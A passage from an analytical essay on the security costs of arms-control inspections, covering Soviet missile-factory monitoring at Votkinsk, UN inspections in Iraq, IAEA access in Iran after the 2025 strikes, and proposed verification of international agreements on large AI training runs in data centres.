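Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. By the end of the month, the machine was in regular use. Lifflander (2015), in the Moscow Times, called the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

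Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets also complained that CargoScan took images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. They cite this as evidence that the Soviets still worried about losing secrets. The On-Site Inspection Agency does not mention image size in its account of the March crisis, so this may have been a separate complaint. A few extra centimetres would have shown slightly more of the neighbouring stages, and the rules already provided for erasing the image and scanning again.

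In March the Soviets let the inspectors look into an open canister but not X-ray a closed one, which suggests that they were worried about stored images. An inspector taking a brief look learns only what he can notice and remember, whereas American analysts could have studied an X-ray image for years. That would also explain the concern about magnetic tapes. But the Soviets could also have argued over procedures to delay the X-ray machine, which their defence industry had never wanted.

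### Violations the inspectors could miss

Officials knew at the time that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. An inspector at the gate in Votkinsk could not see a secret assembly line in another city, or an undeclared missile that had left the plant before July 1988. If CargoScan broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave unscanned. The treaty also did not cover missiles owned by the superpowers' allies. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, West Germany and four Warsaw Pact countries destroyed their own shorter-range missiles between 1991 and 2002, without any verification under the treaty.

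Coe and Vaynman think the monitoring was still good enough to deter cheating. A militarily useful secret force would have needed factories, crews, bases and probably test flights, and any of these might have revealed it. A few hidden missiles would have added little to the thousands of long-range warheads the Soviet Union was allowed to keep. These arguments are reasonable, but they were just as good in 1981, when the United States was asking for far more access.

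The treaty's eventual failure is weak evidence about whether the factory monitoring worked. According to *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017), American officials said that Russia had been violating the treaty since at least 2014. The 13-year limit on monitoring at the gates had expired long before then.

### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

Coe and Vaynman explain the treaty mainly by arguing that the new procedures made inspections much less dangerous and that both governments recognised this. But their evidence also supports another explanation, that inspections had never been as dangerous as Soviet leaders believed and a new leadership realised this.

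Soviet policy changed abruptly. The foreword to UNIDIR's *Verification: The Soviet Stance, Its Past, Present and Future* (1990), a report by two Soviet authors for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the change "dramatic" and dates it to after 1985, the year Gorbachev took power. Several Soviet agencies reviewed the question and decided that earlier fears of inspection had been exaggerated. By late summer 1986, Shevardnadze was openly telling military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough".

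The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed inspections of conventional forces that August. Oleg Grinevski, who led the Soviet side in talks on European security, argued that inspections would help the Soviet Union by letting it see more of the American forces. Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, which he called "all that shame". The political members outvoted him. That autumn Gorbachev's advisers began working on inspection proposals for the missile talks.

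Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman think he meant weaknesses that threatened Soviet officials' careers, not ones the United States could have exploited in a war. Inspections might even have helped Gorbachev by giving him more oversight of the armed forces and the arms industry.

It is hard to separate embarrassment from military weakness, though. If the divisions in Europe were disorganised, NATO would have liked to know. Coe and Vaynman count Britain's depleted stocks in the 1930s as a serious secret, yet they treat Soviet disorder as a minor one. A possible justification is that the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons could deter an attack even if others saw that its army was in poor shape, whereas Britain in 1932 had no comparable deterrent.

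The sources also favour the winners of the argument. Shevardnadze had opposed the generals, and his memoir gives the least flattering account of their motives. Akhromeev's objection in August 1986 concerned army divisions, so it does not show what the military thought an inspector might learn at a missile factory. A factory building a modern intercontinental missile had real secrets, regardless of the army's condition.

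The order of events helps to separate the effect of the new procedures from the effect of the new leadership.

| Date | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–83 | Refuses inspections | Proposes inspections anywhere, at any time |
| Late 1983 | | The Pentagon asks Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates |
| 1986 | The Politburo overrules Akhromeev in August and prepares its own inspection proposals | Sandia works on specific designs, and the government turns to more limited inspections |
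| 1987 | Gorbachev proposes highly intrusive inspections in April, and Soviet negotiators offer access inside factories | Wants inspectors only at the gates, and tries to exclude some American sites |
| March 1990 | Accepts the X-ray machine after the dispute at Votkinsk | Begins regular scans |

Soviet leaders had decided to accept inspectors before anyone had settled how the X-ray would work, and in 1987 they offered more access than the United States wanted. This suggests that something other than the new procedures changed their minds. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a case study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, similarly concludes that the technology was ready before the negotiators raised the subject but had an effect only once the politics had shifted.

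Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that some of the Soviet offers may have been bluffs, like some earlier American ones. But the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser who helped coordinate Soviet arms control policy, show that Soviet officials were seriously considering factory inspections in private before Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986.

The American government moved from inspections of any site to inspections of one factory gate because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. In the last weeks of the talks, after the two sides had agreed on which missiles to ban, the most contentious questions were about American sites that the United States wanted to keep closed.

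### How much verification is enough

In 1987 the United States accepted far weaker inspections in the INF Treaty than it had demanded a few years before, although mobile missiles had not become any easier to find. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, has a general explanation for such changes. In Daley's summary, she argues that technical evidence can show what a monitoring system is likely to catch, but not how much of the remaining risk a government should accept. Politicians decide that, and some use real technical doubts to block agreements they oppose for other reasons.

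The talks on a nuclear test ban are one of the main examples. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that might have been underground tests. By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments also disagreed about how the inspections would work, and in the end they banned all tests except underground ones.

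A calculation shows why experts could not have settled the matter. Suppose that 20 tremors a year remained unexplained, that inspectors picked sites at random, and that they always found the evidence at the right site.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

The difference between three and seven inspections is substantial, so the American demand was not arbitrary. Whether three would have been enough depends on how many tests a cheating state would need and whether a 60 per cent chance of being caught would deter it. American officials who thought a single secret test could be dangerous would have found even seven inspections inadequate. Others could reasonably have accepted three, since a country usually needs a series of tests to develop weapons.

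Opponents of the ban could make the problem look worse by assuming that the Soviet Union would hide its tests well, for example by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how reliably a country could dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and conceal the work. Opponents stressed that it might succeed, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

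Coe and Vaynman's reply to explanations based on domestic politics also applies here, since the Soviet Union would have had no reason to refuse seven inspections if they did it no harm. But the harm need not have been military. Four more visits a year to the sites of tremors would probably have revealed few more secrets, especially if the Soviet Union could choose the route and escort the inspectors. Khrushchev may have refused because he thought he had already made a large concession, or because he expected the Americans to ask for more.

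The two explanations also overlap. A government that expects inspections to expose its own secrets has a reason to decide that fewer are enough, and the United States seems to have done this in 1987. The decision was political, as Gallagher argues, but it was also influenced by the security risk of inspections, as Coe and Vaynman argue.

It is harder to tell how much of the Soviet Union's risk was ever real. Its leaders may have overestimated the danger for decades, or the danger may have been real but declined as they came to think an American attack less likely. The dispute over the X-ray machine shows that some Soviet officials still saw a risk in 1990, even after their government had accepted inspections.

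The factory monitoring shows that procedures can protect a secret even when a banned weapon and a permitted one are almost identical and come from the same plant. It depended on an unusually convenient difference of 20 centimetres in a part that an X-ray could measure from outside. But nobody offered this arrangement to the Soviet leaders of 1983. Better procedures could have produced a treaty several years earlier if those leaders would have accepted them, but if they would have refused, the change of leadership mattered more. A Soviet estimate, made in those years, of what American inspectors could learn at the factory gate would help to settle this, but the accounts that Coe and Vaynman use are mostly memoirs and histories written after the treaty.

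## Inspections in Iraq and Iran: when the inspected state fears attack

Soviet leaders may have accepted inspectors partly because they had stopped expecting an American attack. Iraq in the 1990s and Iran since 2025 had much stronger reasons to expect one. The United States was trying to bring down Iraq's government while UN inspectors worked there. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites twice.

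How much harm the same disclosure does depends on the observer's intentions. Suppose the floor plan of a palace would raise a coup attempt's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent. If the host thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a foreign government will back a coup this year, revealing the plan adds 0.2 percentage points to its yearly risk of overthrow. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, revealing the plan adds 5 points. The real increase could be larger, because a government that has the plan may be more willing to back a coup.

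### Iraq: the office that hid weapons and guarded the president

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It set up a commission, UNSCOM, to check the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA handled the nuclear one. Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes how Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with the paperwork that could have proved it had done so.

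The United States could not tell from outside whether Iraq had disarmed. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq hid most of its biological programme until 1995. Coe and Vaynman conclude that only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington, and that these would have exposed the security arrangements that kept Saddam Hussein alive.

Their evidence comes mainly from a 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. To confirm that the programmes were over, inspectors had to visit the office's buildings and question its staff. Anyone who worked out how the office was organised in order to find hidden weapons would also have learned a good deal about Saddam's bodyguard. Limiting a search of the office's files, or an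 interview with its staff, to its concealment work is much harder than limiting an X-ray to one stage of a missile, as the two governments could do at Votkinsk.

Saddam's palaces posed a similar problem. They were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them.

These secrets were valuable because the United States was running a covert campaign to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts had all failed, but they showed that the danger to him was real. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and, according to reports that Koblentz collected, used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, also spoke of American "piggybacking" on the commission for intelligence operations in *Disarming Iraq*, the Arms Control Association's record of a 2002 press conference.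 Tucker thought UNSCOM had lost the battle for public opinion because this was revealed.

In recordings that American-led forces captured in 2003, Iraqi officials at Saddam's private meetings discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Iraq's behaviour was consistent with this concern, as almost all the visits it obstructed were to the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. These sites were also the hardest subjects in negotiations.

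The recordings are unusually good evidence because the speakers were not trying to persuade foreigners. The pattern of obstruction is slightly weaker evidence, because after 1995 UNSCOM was looking for the organisations that had hidden the weapons and so asked to enter exactly these sites. A fuller test would compare obstruction at these sites with obstruction at others where inspectors arrived just as suddenly and asked for as much access.

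Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it still had weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime's safety might also explain the refusals, but this had little effect on policy.

### Other explanations for Iraq's behaviour

The best-known alternative is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, defends this view using the FBI's interrogations of Saddam after his capture. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections of 2002–03, also considered it in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today. But he found it peculiar that Iraq would keep up the pretence until foreign troops occupied the country.

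The captured records give little support to the explanation that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found no evidence for it and ample evidence against it, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds nothing new in its favour. In 1998, shortly before the inspections ended, Saddam complained to his own officials that they too might suspect him of hiding weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." This remark does not settle the matter, because he would have known he had nothing even if he was bluffing. The stronger evidence is that the recordings do not seem to show officials planning a bluff. Saddam's later statements to the FBI may be less reliable, because by then he had a reputation to defend.

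*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues instead that Iraqi leaders stopped believing that compliance would end the sanctions. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

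Iraqi disclosures up to 1995 fit this account well. Iraq tended to admit only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it expected any new admission to bring more punishment. Western suppliers had told UNSCOM that Iraq imported nearly 39 tons of material for growing bacteria in 1988, but UNSCOM could account for only 22. In May 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, suggested finding a way to explain the missing 17 tons without admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into warheads. That July, Iraq admitted to a biological programme but denied having made weapons. In August Kamil fled to Jordan and told the inspectors about the warheads. Within two weeks, Iraqi officials had put a large collection of documents in a henhouse on his farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there.

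Once Kamil had talked, Iraq had little reason to hide what he knew. Existing openness therefore left Iraq with less to lose by disclosing, as the theory predicts. But the new documents convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar, so Iraq was right to expect that honesty would bring more suspicion.

A third explanation is that Saddam had poor control over his subordinates. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this the "cheater's dilemma": officials feared that a disclosure might anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. After Kamil defected, even Iraq's top leaders were unsure what he could reveal. Poor control helps to explain lost records and contradictory declarations. It explains the blocked visits to palaces less convincingly, because junior officials are unlikely to have blocked them on their own.

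Blix also suggested pride as a reason for Iraq's obstruction. He found it hard to understand why Iraqis had argued over whether five inspectors or ten could enter a house that turned out to be empty. Pride could explain some of the pettier quarrels, but not why most of the obstruction happened at the sites that protected Saddam.

The strongest explanations for Iraq's obstruction are therefore fear for the regime's security and disbelief that sanctions would end. A government worried about its security would block visits to its guards and palaces but let inspectors into ordinary factories, while one that has given up on sanctions relief has no reason to cooperate anywhere. Iraq followed the first pattern for much of the 1990s and the second in August 1998, when it ended cooperation with both UNSCOM and the IAEA. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the security explanation mainly for the period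 after 1998, when overthrowing Saddam had become official American policy. But the concentration of obstructed visits at sites tied to the guards and palaces suggests that security fears mattered earlier too.

Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that Iraq could have accepted any inspection if inspections had not endangered the regime. This seems too strong. If Iraq expected sanctions to continue whatever it did, it had little to gain from admitting even harmless inspectors.

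Iraq's behaviour in 2002–03 is hard to explain under either theory. It let inspectors back in when an American invasion was more likely than ever, and Blix said Iraq never denied them access. *Sanctions with Inspectors* concedes that its theory fails this test. The security explanation can still hold if refusing had become even more dangerous than opening up. In 1996 Iraq could turn inspectors away and expect more sanctions or perhaps some air strikes, but in late 2002 a refusal would probably have brought an immediate invasion. Fear of attack therefore makes a state less willing to accept inspectors only if keeping them out offers some protection.

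### Placing secrets together on purpose

If other secrets at a site make a state less willing to admit inspectors, a state that wants to keep them out could move secrets to the places they need to see. Iraq's Special Security Office both guarded Saddam and hid his weapons, but none of the evidence shows that Iraq combined these jobs to keep inspectors out. Both jobs required people Saddam trusted completely, and he had few of them.

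But Iraq gained from the overlap. It negotiated special procedures for the palaces and other "presidential sites" directly with the UN secretary-general, and Tucker thought this seriously damaged UNSCOM's authority. If labeling a site brings gentler inspections, a host has a reason to label many sites and then move sensitive work into them.

A state that wants an agreement has much less reason to make the trade-off between transparency and security more severe. A host that made it severe enough to rule out every deal would lose its own share of the savings. The host could still gain if it expected the other side to settle for less access than that side needed, or if it planned to arm and wanted a respectable reason to refuse inspectors. Refusing them is risky, because the other side may treat the refusal as proof of guilt, as the United States did with Iraq.

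Outsiders would struggle to prove that a state had done this. They could ask whether it combined the activities before or after talks on inspection began, whether the move made military or economic sense, and whether the state turned down help to separate them. Even then, the state may have had an innocent reason. Iran stored enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where it was harder for satellites to see and for inspectors to reach quickly, but also harder to bomb.

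Negotiators can reduce the problem by requiring the host to keep the activity the agreement limits at a few dedicated sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. But if the host fears an air strike, gathering the activity in a few known places creates a different danger, because it makes the activity easier to target. The 2015 agreement with Iran is an example.

### Why the 2015 agreement left military sites mostly alone

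Under that agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors closely monitored its reactors and centrifuge plants but not its military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of high explosives a nuclear bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman explain this difference by co-location. A visit to a centrifuge plant revealed little about the rest of Iran's forces, while easy access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future war.

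The claim that the agreement included no monitoring of military facilities is slightly overstated, because Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which let the IAEA ask for access to other locations. But the right to ask for access was very different from having inspectors regularly at a base.

The arrangement has other possible explanations. A country cannot build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who monitor these materials closely need to see less elsewhere. Iran may also have wanted to hide past work. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. The inspection rules fit all three explanations, and telling them apart would require a record of what Iranian negotiators said to each other.

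Even the monitoring of civilian plants might have helped an attacker. In April 2015, when the two sides had agreed only on the outline of a deal, the political scientist Austin Long argued in Good Authority's *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* that supporters of bombing Iran should welcome the deal for three military reasons.

First, inspectors would continuously watch the industry that made Iran's centrifuge parts. Critics of a strike said that Iran could quickly rebuild because the United States did not know where it made these parts. American planners could now use what the inspectors learned to choose targets. Second, Iran would have to put most of its centrifuges at Natanz, which was easier to bomb than the more deeply buried plant at Fordow. Third, more inspections would improve American intelligence on the entire programme. Even evasion would help, because analysts could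 concentrate on the subjects that Iran was most evasive about.

Only the first and third reasons are about transparency. Moving centrifuges to Natanz would make them easier to destroy even if no inspector visited. The third reason also applies to Iraq, because a host that blocks a visit may reveal which buildings matter most to it. Tucker suggested watching from the air during inspections in case Iraqis carried documents out of the back door. A state that fears attack may therefore lose some security by refusing inspections as well as by accepting them.

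Long was trying to win over hawks, so he had reason to stress how useful the information would be. He was also making a forecast about a deal that did not last. The United States left it in 2018, and by February 2021 the IAEA had lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. When the bombing began in 2025, the agency's direct knowledge of the supply chain was more than four years old.

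### Inspections after the strikes of June 2025

The table follows IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board in June, and later news coverage.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joins in on 22 June. The IAEA withdraws its inspectors by the end of the month. |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. |
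| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. |
| 20 November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands information on Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement. |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the IAEA stops its inspections. |
| June and September 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant. |
| 19 November 2026 | The United States, Britain, France and Germany press Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. |

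Some inspections went ahead after the first attacks. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). But a year later Iran had still not let them into any of the bombed nuclear facilities, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The only inspections in the preceding quarter were at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

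The most important material that inspectors can no longer check is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Grossi has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen Iran's since June 2025.

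Inspectors have also never seen Iran's newest enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and they were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

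Satellites can fill only part of this gap. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels, but commercial images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran cites the threat of attack as its reason for refusing normal inspections. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that they would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". In November it said that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening more strikes (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, Iranian state media, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

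The fear is easy to believe. The February attacks came two days after a round of indirect talks between the United States and Iran, which Grossi attended to advise on verification. Iran might reasonably conclude that negotiating would not protect it.

The trade-off here is close to what Vaynman calls immutable. To show that it has not diverted its uranium, Iran has to let inspectors locate and measure it, and an attacker would also want to know its location. Covering other equipment in the tunnels would not hide where the uranium is.

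But a government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would also refuse, and would close the same sites. Iran had already reduced its openness in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day the board passed a critical resolution, and the IAEA had already reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. No new attack prompted that decision. Fear of attack probably explains part of Iran's refusal, but the record does not show how much.

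### Whether inspection data helped the attackers

Iran's most specific complaint about secrecy concerns an inspection at Fordow on 14 May 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) acknowledges that inspectors took some pages of a design document to Vienna instead of leaving them at the plant. The pages described part of the plant's interior. The agency returned them on 26 May and expressed regret, but said that nothing in them compromised the plant's security. Iran called the removal a breach of the inspection agreement and withdrew its approval of the two inspectors. The United States bombed Fordow less than six weeks after the inspection.

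The IAEA's reports and the news agencies' coverage contain no evidence that the pages reached the United States or Israel, or that anyone used them to plan the attack, though the timing makes Iran's suspicion understandable. The agency is judging its own staff when it says the contents were harmless, and Iran had a political interest in making the incident look serious.

Iran's more recent concern is that information about its nuclear programme might be misused in future. It wrote to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for such information, which it said must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The reward could tempt an inspector to sell secrets, but it is not evidence that any inspector has. It could equally suggest that the United States was not getting what it wanted from the inspectors.

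The choice of targets offers some indirect evidence about whether inspections helped the attackers. The IAEA confirms that the June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities unaffected, mostly reactors and laboratories. The facilities that were bombed included the main enrichment plants and the sites that processed uranium. The attackers seem to have chosen sites for their function, not for how much inspectors had seen of them. Iran says that the new plant at Isfahan was also attacked, although no inspector had been there. If so, the attackers could hit at least one site without help from an inspection.

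Inspections may still have helped attackers in smaller ways. Inspectors knew how many centrifuges a plant had and roughly how it was laid out, which could help planners choose a bomb or judge the damage afterwards. A strike on something whose location or design outsiders could have learned only from inspectors would be better evidence that inspections helped, but such a case would be hard to find without access to the attackers' files.

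### When a third-party inspector lowers the cost

A third-party inspector that reports only whether the host is complying makes inspections safer only while both sides trust it. Iraq stopped trusting UNSCOM to keep secrets unrelated to compliance. If an agency won back that trust by refusing to deal with any intelligence service, it would have trouble finding hidden sites, so the other side might stop relying on it to catch violations.

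Tucker thought inspectors could be effective only if they knew where to look in Iraq, a country the size of California. He wanted the United States and others to share sensitive intelligence with them and provide surveillance aircraft. The inspectors would then depend on the United States, the government Iraq feared most.

Blix tried to use intelligence without working for the agencies that supplied it. He described his commission, UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, as independent of them. Inspectors found something at only three of the many sites that the agencies suggested, and none of the finds involved weapons of mass destruction. There turned out to be almost nothing to find, so these results are weak evidence of how useful such tips would be against a real programme.

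UNMOVIC got much better access than UNSCOM had, and Blix credited this partly to his staff's efforts not to humiliate or provoke the Iraqis. Greater independence may have helped too. But Iraq was also facing an invasion, which was probably a stronger reason to grant access, so the comparison cannot show how much difference the inspectors themselves made.

The IAEA falls short of the ideal third party because its member states decide what it should tell them. In November 2025 its board asked for reports on Iran's uranium that included the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". The United States sits on that board, so a full answer would tell one of Iran's attackers where the uranium was, even if no inspector leaked anything. The agency's reports also reach the press quickly. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw its confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026,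 the day member states received it.

The board could instead ask the agency to confirm the total amount of uranium and keep the locations secret. This would reduce the risk to Iran, but the other members would have to take more on trust, and inspectors' movements might still reveal the sites. The four Western powers already say they trust the agency. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they call its work "professional, independent, and impartial". Their praise is unlikely to reassure Iran, because the group includes the United States.

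Inspectors also cannot promise a state that it won't be attacked. In 2002 Robert Gallucci, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, said that inspections in Iraq could work only if Iraq understood that it would be invaded if it refused them and would not be if it accepted them. Iraq accepted inspections that November, and the United States invaded four months later.

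## AI data centres: what inspectors could learn beyond the training run

Inspectors in Iraq and Iran looked for weapons work that a government might have hidden among its other secrets. An agreement on AI could send inspectors into data centres, where the work they checked might run on the same machines as commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Outsiders can already see many of these buildings, but this monitoring exists only in proposals.

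### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, reasons from one hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) that would use more than a set amount of compute. Larger runs would be illegal unless the country declared them and let the other side monitor them. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large chip clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare a narrow selection of these records with chip inventories. It could ask for managed access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation.

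This agreement would give each country warning of what the other was building, but would not limit how capable an AI system could become. Daley thinks both might want that if neither expects a small, temporary lead in AI to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to give its rival warning. Daley assumes that the two countries want a deal and asks how the monitoring would affect their chances of reaching one.

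Some proposals would require more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using satellites and a form of challenge inspection borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft's staff rules include criminal penalties for leaks, which could deter individuals but would not stop a government from using what its own inspectors reported. Daley's joint secretariat would give the rival government less direct access to the records, provided that both countries trusted the secretariat.

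### What a monitor would ask for

Daley lists five kinds of information a monitor might want: chip inventories, how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used, network traffic and the training workload itself. Together these could show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Daley does not say which kind of information would reveal which secret, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

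| Information | What it would help to prove | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most compute the site could supply | How much compute the armed forces could take over in a crisis, and how far it depends on one supplier |
| Connections between chips | Whether the chips could train one large model together | Shortages of networking equipment, and the design of the cluster |
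| Utilisation | How much chip time declared work took up | Spare capacity, breakdowns and how quickly the site could switch to new work |
| Network traffic | Whether activity matches the declarations | Who else uses the site and when, and how the laboratory divides a run among its chips |
| Workload records | How much compute a run used and what it produced | The laboratory's training methods and data, or the purpose of a military model |

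Inspectors at an AI data centre could learn about the declared run and about everything else at the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between confirming that declared work was what the operator said it was and confirming that nobody carried out undeclared work, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. The first task mainly puts the laboratory's secrets at risk, while the second threatens those of the site's other users.

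For the second task, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of accounting. The data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a prohibited run. An example with invented numbers shows how much of the site's work this could expose. Suppose that the threshold is $10^{27}$ operations and that a site has 400,000 chips, each doing $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. The whole site could reach the threshold in

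$$\frac{10^{27}}{400{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 29 days. That is 8 per cent of a year, so the monitor would have to account for at least 92 per cent of the site's chip time. If the armed forces used 15 per cent of it, the host could not simply withhold their records, because the gap would be long enough for nearly two secret runs.

Splitting a run among several sites makes the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could combine data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Eighty such sites would match the compute of the large one in the example. A monitor may need to include sites this small to avoid missing a violation, and it would then see the work of many more firms and agencies.

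Better training methods would also increase the access a monitor would need. If a new method let a laboratory build an equally capable model with a third of the compute, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds to catch it. The site could then complete a prohibited run in under 10 days, so the monitor could leave less than 3 per cent of the site's time unexplained. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more compute when it answers questions. Training compute may therefore stop being a useful sign of what a country is building.

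### The most intrusive methods are the readiest

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if a host let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as possible with current means, though it cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough auditing the paper discusses is not yet feasible. It would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and a constant watch for deception.

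Methods that reveal less need more development. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The host might have to reveal only the general area, and no inspector would enter the building. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

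Checking workloads is harder still. A monitor could repeat part of a declared run in a data centre that both countries trusted, and see whether it got the same result. The laboratory would have to send its code and data there, so a leak would expose the most valuable secrets in the table. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Other designs would let a monitor check the work without seeing it. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the monitor keep only a digital fingerprint of the site's network traffic, to be compared later with the declared work.

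Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because more access, such as physical inspection, can often make up for missing technology. This helps detection but worsens the security problem, because access is what a host with other secrets at the site is least willing to give. If the two countries needed an agreement next year, it would have to rely mostly on the methods that reveal the most to inspectors.

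### Sharing machines with the armed forces

The security a state would lose by granting that access depends on who else uses the machines. Daley says that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence and the military, but gives no example of a cluster that serves all four.

There is better evidence that the same companies serve both commercial and military customers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies to build military applications on the companies' most advanced models. It also describes the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through a single command system, in which AI would sort incoming information for commanders. Part of the plan covers nuclear command and control.

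These partnerships do not show that the military systems share a building with commercial ones. Governments usually require classified work to run on isolated systems, which may already keep it away from the clusters that train commercial models. If so, co-location is a smaller problem than Daley fears, at least for the most sensitive work. Less sensitive military work, such as planning supplies or maintenance, could more easily share a commercial cloud.

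A company with both commercial and military customers could still give away secrets through its staff. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower programmes partly because these need no new technology. But an engineer who has worked on a commercial model and its military version knows about both. A monitor can restrict its questions but cannot be sure that the answers reveal nothing else, as with the staff of Iraq's Special Security Office.

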